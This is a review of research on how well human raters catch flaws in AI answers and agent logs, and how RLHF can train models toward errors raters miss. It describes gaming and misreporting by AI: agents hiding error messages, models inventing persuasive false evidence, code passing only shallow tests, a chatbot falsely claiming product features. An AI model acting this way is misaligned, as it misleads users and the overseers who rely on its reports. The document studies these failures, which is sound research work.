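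There is even less evidence about headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Friedman and colleagues note that few researchers have compared paragraphs with bullet points. Bullets might help a rater check requirements one by one. They might also hide a gap in an argument, because writers often drop words such as "because" and "therefore" when they turn a paragraph into a list. The closest evidence is from translation, where professionals tended to correct fewer wrong pronouns when each sentence appeared in its own box. A direct test would change an answer's formatting but not its words.

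### Explanations that raise acceptance

An explanation gives a rater more to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI answers to hard science and math problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, shows how well people told wrong answers from right ones.

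| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

According to the paper's figures, people accepted wrong answers just as often with a reasoning trace as without one. The abstract nevertheless states that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, though by only about four points for wrong ones.

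The abstract also describes arguments for and against as the only format that truly helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but traces helped just as much as measured by d′. People who saw both sides were more willing to reject answers, so they caught more of the wrong ones but also rejected more of the right ones. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance. For a developer mainly concerned about missed flaws, it still matters that traces left the share of wrong answers people caught at 46%.

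The effect of showing an explanation may depend on what the rater knows. People who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and 59% with a trace. Those who said they knew the answer at once did best without an explanation, judging 80% correctly.

Even a conversation before the answer can affect how closely people check it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three AI recommendations each for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. The requirements stayed on the screen.

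People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted a larger share of recommendations unchanged, both flawed (52% compared with 39%) and sound (76% compared with 61%). If a request for changes counts as reporting a flaw, d′ is about 0.66 with questions and 0.56 without. The questions therefore seem to have made people less inclined to ask for changes, but no worse at telling flawed recommendations from sound ones.

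Some of this difference is harmless, because the chatbot had already taken these people's preferences into account. They asked to change 11% of recommendations for reasons of taste, compared with 19% in the other group. They also named the broken requirement in a smaller share of flawed recommendations (30% compared with 38%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

A clearer difference appeared within the group that answered questions. People in it named 37% of the broken requirements on topics the chatbot had not asked about, but only 23% on topics it had. Someone who has just said they will install the lock themselves may regard installation as settled and overlook the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues point out that the parts of the recommendation on topics the chatbot had asked about also matched what the person had just requested, which could have made them more convincing.

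The researchers chose broken requirements because factual errors were too hard to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a claim that contradicted its linked source.

### Reviewing what an agent did

When an AI agent browses the web or edits files, its final answer may not show where it went wrong. Many agents therefore keep a log of their actions, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

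In the first study, participants used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of them noticed. Many participants found the agent's logs long and repetitive.

The second study tested three shorter views of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist compared the result with the task's requirements and listed the agent's assumptions. People identified 39% of the wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each view was used with different tasks, so part of the gap may be due to the tasks, and each received only about 23 judgments of wrong results.

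Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. A flowchart can show that an agent opened the right website and looked up prices without showing that it read the wrong row. The diagram in the study by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues may have worked better because it included every number and operation, so students could redo the arithmetic.

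A diagram of the agent's actions can still help when the flaw is in how the steps connect. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat view of completed agent runs with a workflow view. The workflow view gave clearer support in the two tasks where the error was visible in the workflow's structure. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location, and a diagram of the steps doesn't show that the place is fictional.

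In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with this version and 35 out of 48 with an ordinary log. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each version, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting sound results. When they wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

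The checklist's green check marks may have added to this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so it showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it.

Logs can also differ from what the agent did. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) gives an example in which the agent's action log listed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. A reviewer who reads only the log can't catch this. Participants usually checked whether the final screenshot matched what they expected. Some overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept working and they assumed it would correct itself later.

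### The formats people like

People don't always catch the most flaws in the format they prefer, though developers often choose a layout by asking users which one they prefer. In *What if you said that differently?* (2023), Malaviya, Lee and colleagues tested five formats for explaining answers from GPT-3.5. They showed people explanations of wrong answers, asked for written feedback, and had the model use the feedback to try again. People found explanations made up of quoted sentences the easiest to comment on, but on general reading questions, feedback on these explanations led to a correct answer 30% of the time, the lowest rate of the five formats.

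The best format also depended on the subject. Step-by-step procedures did best on general questions, at 39%, and worst on medical ones, at 9%. Participants knew every answer was wrong, so the study measured how useful their feedback was to the model, not how many flaws they would have noticed.

In newer studies, people who approve of an explanation often accept the answer too. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and reasoning traces 57% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people who had answered the chatbot's questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt less need to double-check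 its recommendations.

The evidence from Lim and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Plans received 13 votes for most helpful format, while chains of steps and subproblems each received 11, which is nearly a tie. Participants most often chose chains as the format that made incorrect steps easiest to detect.

In other cases, people liked a format that also helped them check answers. Students rated the interactive displays higher than ordinary text and located more errors with them. The checklist for reviewing agents had the best average ranking and the highest accuracy of the three short views. People rated arguments for and against an answer as helpful 72% of the time, and caught the most wrong answers with them.

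These three formats put things that need comparing close together: a number and the question it came from, a requirement and the result, or an argument and the case against it. Formats that mainly make an answer easier to follow may make people feel they have checked it when they haven't. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

Flaws were also far more common in these studies than they would be in much ordinary rating work. Flawed items made up 43% of the comparison of six reasoning formats and 90% of the test of interactive displays. People who expect flaws to be rare stop looking sooner, so a layout that helped suspicious participants compare details might be less useful to a rater who expects the next answer to be fine.

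## What models learn from the flaws raters miss

Because RLHF makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, it can also spread the flaws that raters regularly overlook.

### Higher approval without fewer errors

Suppose two models each get 30% of tasks wrong. Raters catch 90% of the first model's errors but only 40% of the second's, and they never reject a correct answer.

| | First model | Second model |
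|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong but approved | 3% | 18% |
| All approved answers | 73% | 88% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 4% | 20% |

Training on these ratings favors the second model, although it is correct no more often than the first. It could get two-thirds of its tasks wrong and still receive slightly more approval than the first model.

If raters never reject a correct answer, the approval rate is 1 − e × h, where e is the share of answers that are wrong and h is the hit rate. Training can raise approval by lowering either one. If raters missed all kinds of error equally often, h would be the same for every model. The ratings would be less informative, but only a more accurate model could win more approval. The ratings become misleading when some errors are easier to miss than others.

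Review time can therefore change which model gets the higher approval rate. Suppose raters find conspicuous errors with a search time constant of 5 seconds and subtle ones with a constant of 60 seconds. One model makes a conspicuous error in 15% of its answers, and another makes a subtle error in 30%. Raters who spend 20 seconds on each answer approve 85% of the first model's answers and 91% of the second's. Raters who spend 120 seconds approve 85% and 74%, which puts the first, more accurate model ahead.

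This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 15% are obviously wrong and 15% are subtly wrong, and raters reject only the obvious errors. If training removed only those errors, 82% of the remaining answers would be correct and 18% subtly wrong. The model would be more accurate, but raters who used to catch half of its errors would now catch none.

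A model can learn to exploit a rating bias only if the bias depends on something in its answers. Crowdworkers missed most of the false facts in assertively worded answers, so training on their ratings would probably encourage assertive wording. The French arena's penalty for answers that appear all at once would mainly add noise, because the same text could also appear gradually.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

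OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from Christiano and colleagues' work on short video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The researchers solved this without changing the task, by adding thick white lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge. More viewing time would probably have helped little, because the original picture had few clues to depth. OpenAI doesn't report how often the trick worked before or after the change.

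### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical theory of such cases. Their rater sees only some evidence of what an AI agent did, such as a log, and estimates how good the result was:

estimated value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is what the rater sees, s is one possible course of events, B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives it, and G(s) is its true value. The sum covers every course of events the rater considers possible. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to maximize the rater's estimate instead of the true value.

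In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees no error in the log doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a failed installation is worth −10 and a skipped one 0, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a log with no error hides a failure. The rater then values that log at −1 and a log with a visible error at −10, so the agent gains 9 points by hiding the error from a failed installation. The gain would be smaller if the rater thought a hidden failure was more likely.

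Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the agent's work by more than they would if it acted in the best way, and its rating rises. They also define overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that raters won't underestimate its work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. An agent might similarly fill a log with unwanted details to prove that an installation succeeded. The researchers prove that if the behavior that looks best isn't actually the best, training toward it produces at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

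Raters who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, including how often it hid errors, would give it the right rating on average. A developer could also try to correct for the raters' limited view. In four simulated tests where standard RLHF failed, this correction led to the best behavior three times, once by what the researchers consider luck. But it requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given log, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so a developer can't learn from the ratings how much people would object to the agent turning them off.

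A time limit can also leave raters with a partial view, since someone with time to read only a tenth of a long log may never reach the error message. The theory applies only loosely here because it assumes that what raters see depends on what happened, whereas what a hurried rater sees also depends on which parts they choose to read.

### Wrong answers after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. Its models had 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones.

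In the reading task, the model received two possible answers to a question about a passage, chose one and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments.

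The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model trained on general votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
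| Reading, general votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved the trained models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The first column of figures covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a different mix of tasks. Greater leniency can't fully explain the results either. The starting model got about half of the reading questions right, and accuracy barely changed, so someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong about half the time. After training, the raters in the first row were wrong more often than that.

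After training, the model argued more convincingly for wrong answers to reading questions. Before training, it sometimes started arguing for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as false statistics, was more believable. It also picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer.

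Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of the programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and was caught. Wrong programs from the trained model also had more tangled logic, which pushed raters to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They contained fewer of the obvious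 mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Lower effort doesn't explain the misses. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the untrained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's.

### Was the time limit to blame?

The reading raters didn't have time to read the whole passage. At 240 words a minute, its roughly 3,750 words would take almost 16 minutes. The raters had 3 minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it, and they used all of that time. They could still look up a quotation, but they had no time to check whether the rest of the passage contradicted it. More time would probably have helped them catch selective quotation.

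But Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their study can't show how much the limit mattered. The programming raters needed only about nine of their ten minutes on average, and many of their misses came from tests that were too simple.

The time limits also applied only after training, when people judged the finished models. One of the reading reward models was trained on judgments made without a time limit. The other was trained on votes from website users, who set their own pace, though the researchers suspect that such users often spend only about a minute. The programming reward came from two tests. The results are therefore evidence about training toward what raters accept, for whatever reason, and don't isolate time pressure as the cause.

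An experiment could test whether hurried ratings teach a model to make errors that hurried raters miss. It would collect ratings of the same answers under two time limits, such as 3 and 30 minutes, and train a copy of the same model on each set. Experts with no time limit would then count each model's errors, and new raters would try to catch them under both limits. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on 3-minute ratings should make more errors that 3-minute raters miss than the model trained on 30-minute ratings.

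### A partial replication with the opposite result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and reran part of the reading experiment. They report two major problems. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The code also cut the passages given to the model being trained to a few hundred tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to find the right answer.

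The rerun with the original settings gave much the same result as the original, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. The model had also learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, although the figures in the article's appendix are 36% and 70%.

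When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. The article also attributes the entire original decline to the missing text, but that can't be the full explanation, because the newer model or the new prompts must have helped stop the decline.

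The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because real raters with little time can't check every answer against a long text. Limiting it this way is reasonable for imitating a rater who never opens the passage. But their reason justifies less well cutting the text for the model in training, because little except sounding right could then raise that model's reward.

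The rerun had no human raters, so it did not test whether people would still accept more of the wrong answers. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and the filtering example showed that a model's remaining errors can become harder to catch as its accuracy rises. Chandna and colleagues also lacked the computing resources to rerun the other reading setup, and they made only small checks of the programming task. In that task, about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The researchers accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

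### Changing the feedback and measuring the model

No published experiment seems to have varied how long people take to rate and then measured the trained model's errors. The closest experiment varied when the rater gave feedback. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, but could see little about the products. A larger language model played the shopper and rated the service. It gave its rating either right after the conversation or after learning the simulated result of its purchase, including whether the product met the requirement.

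The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. The shoppers rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit score in the table is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
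| Satisfaction right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would consider the chatbots equally good. The experiment gives good evidence that what a rater knows when rating can change how a model treats people. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, and the late rater had information that spending longer on the conversation would not have revealed. Slower rating would help in a similar way only if raters used the time to find out such facts.

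Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked more closely at the models trained on immediate ratings. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterward. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggest that it had become less likely to report the facts, rather than confused about the products. The models came from the earlier project, so this is not an independent replication.

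Another experiment, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, changed what human raters could consult but measured the effect only on the reward model. The same annotators labeled three comparable sets of preference data.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and guidelines | 72.1 |
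| The full procedure, with search engines and other language models | 74.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the smallest gain could be chance. The gain from the full procedure is much larger and fits the idea that raters need a way to check claims, though the tools may also have made them spend longer on each answer. A higher benchmark score means the reward model more often prefers the better response, but it doesn't measure how many hidden errors a chatbot trained with that model would make.

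Some newer work changes the rating form. *onPanda* (2026) compares a tool for correcting a model's text token by token with the common methods of editing a finished answer and ranking four answers. The researchers point out that the tools differ in interface as well as method, so the study can't show which is responsible for any difference in results. A developer who switched both at once couldn't tell either.

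In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watch two videos of a robot side by side and write their own criteria for comparing them. As the robot improves, the criteria shift to whatever it still gets wrong. A fixed form can't adapt, so a flaw it doesn't list may persist. But raters can write criteria only for flaws they notice. Writing their own criteria would not have helped with the robot hand until someone realized that it wasn't holding anything.

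### What automatic checks can replace

When software can fully test an answer, developers don't need raters to notice its errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, counting a program as correct only if it passed every available test, 34 on average. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

But the two simple tests that produced misleading programs were also an automatic check. A check removes the problem only to the extent that it covers what can go wrong. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, it will pass two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time and 34 tests 17% of the time. Real tests aren't random, and they can all miss a rare input that nobody thought to test, no matter how many there are. Output tests also don't reward readable code, so a correct program may still be hard to maintain.

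Many qualities have no automatic test. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes human feedback as particularly useful for intuitions that people can easily express but developers find hard to turn into rules. A program can check the arithmetic in a financial summary, but deciding whether the summary plays down a serious risk takes judgment. If training combines automatic checks with human ratings, the arithmetic should improve, but raters could still approve a misleading emphasis.

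Replacing people with language models hasn't fully solved this. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human filtering. The language models that filtered the data were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Human judgments also help developers decide whether a model is safe. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) says these judgments are used in safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behavior). It also cites a review finding that most major RLHF papers don't report how well their raters agreed. When the same kind of rater supplies both the training data and the final evaluation, a model that makes more of the errors those raters miss can appear to have improved, as the models in the first example would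 to anyone who judged them by their approval rates.
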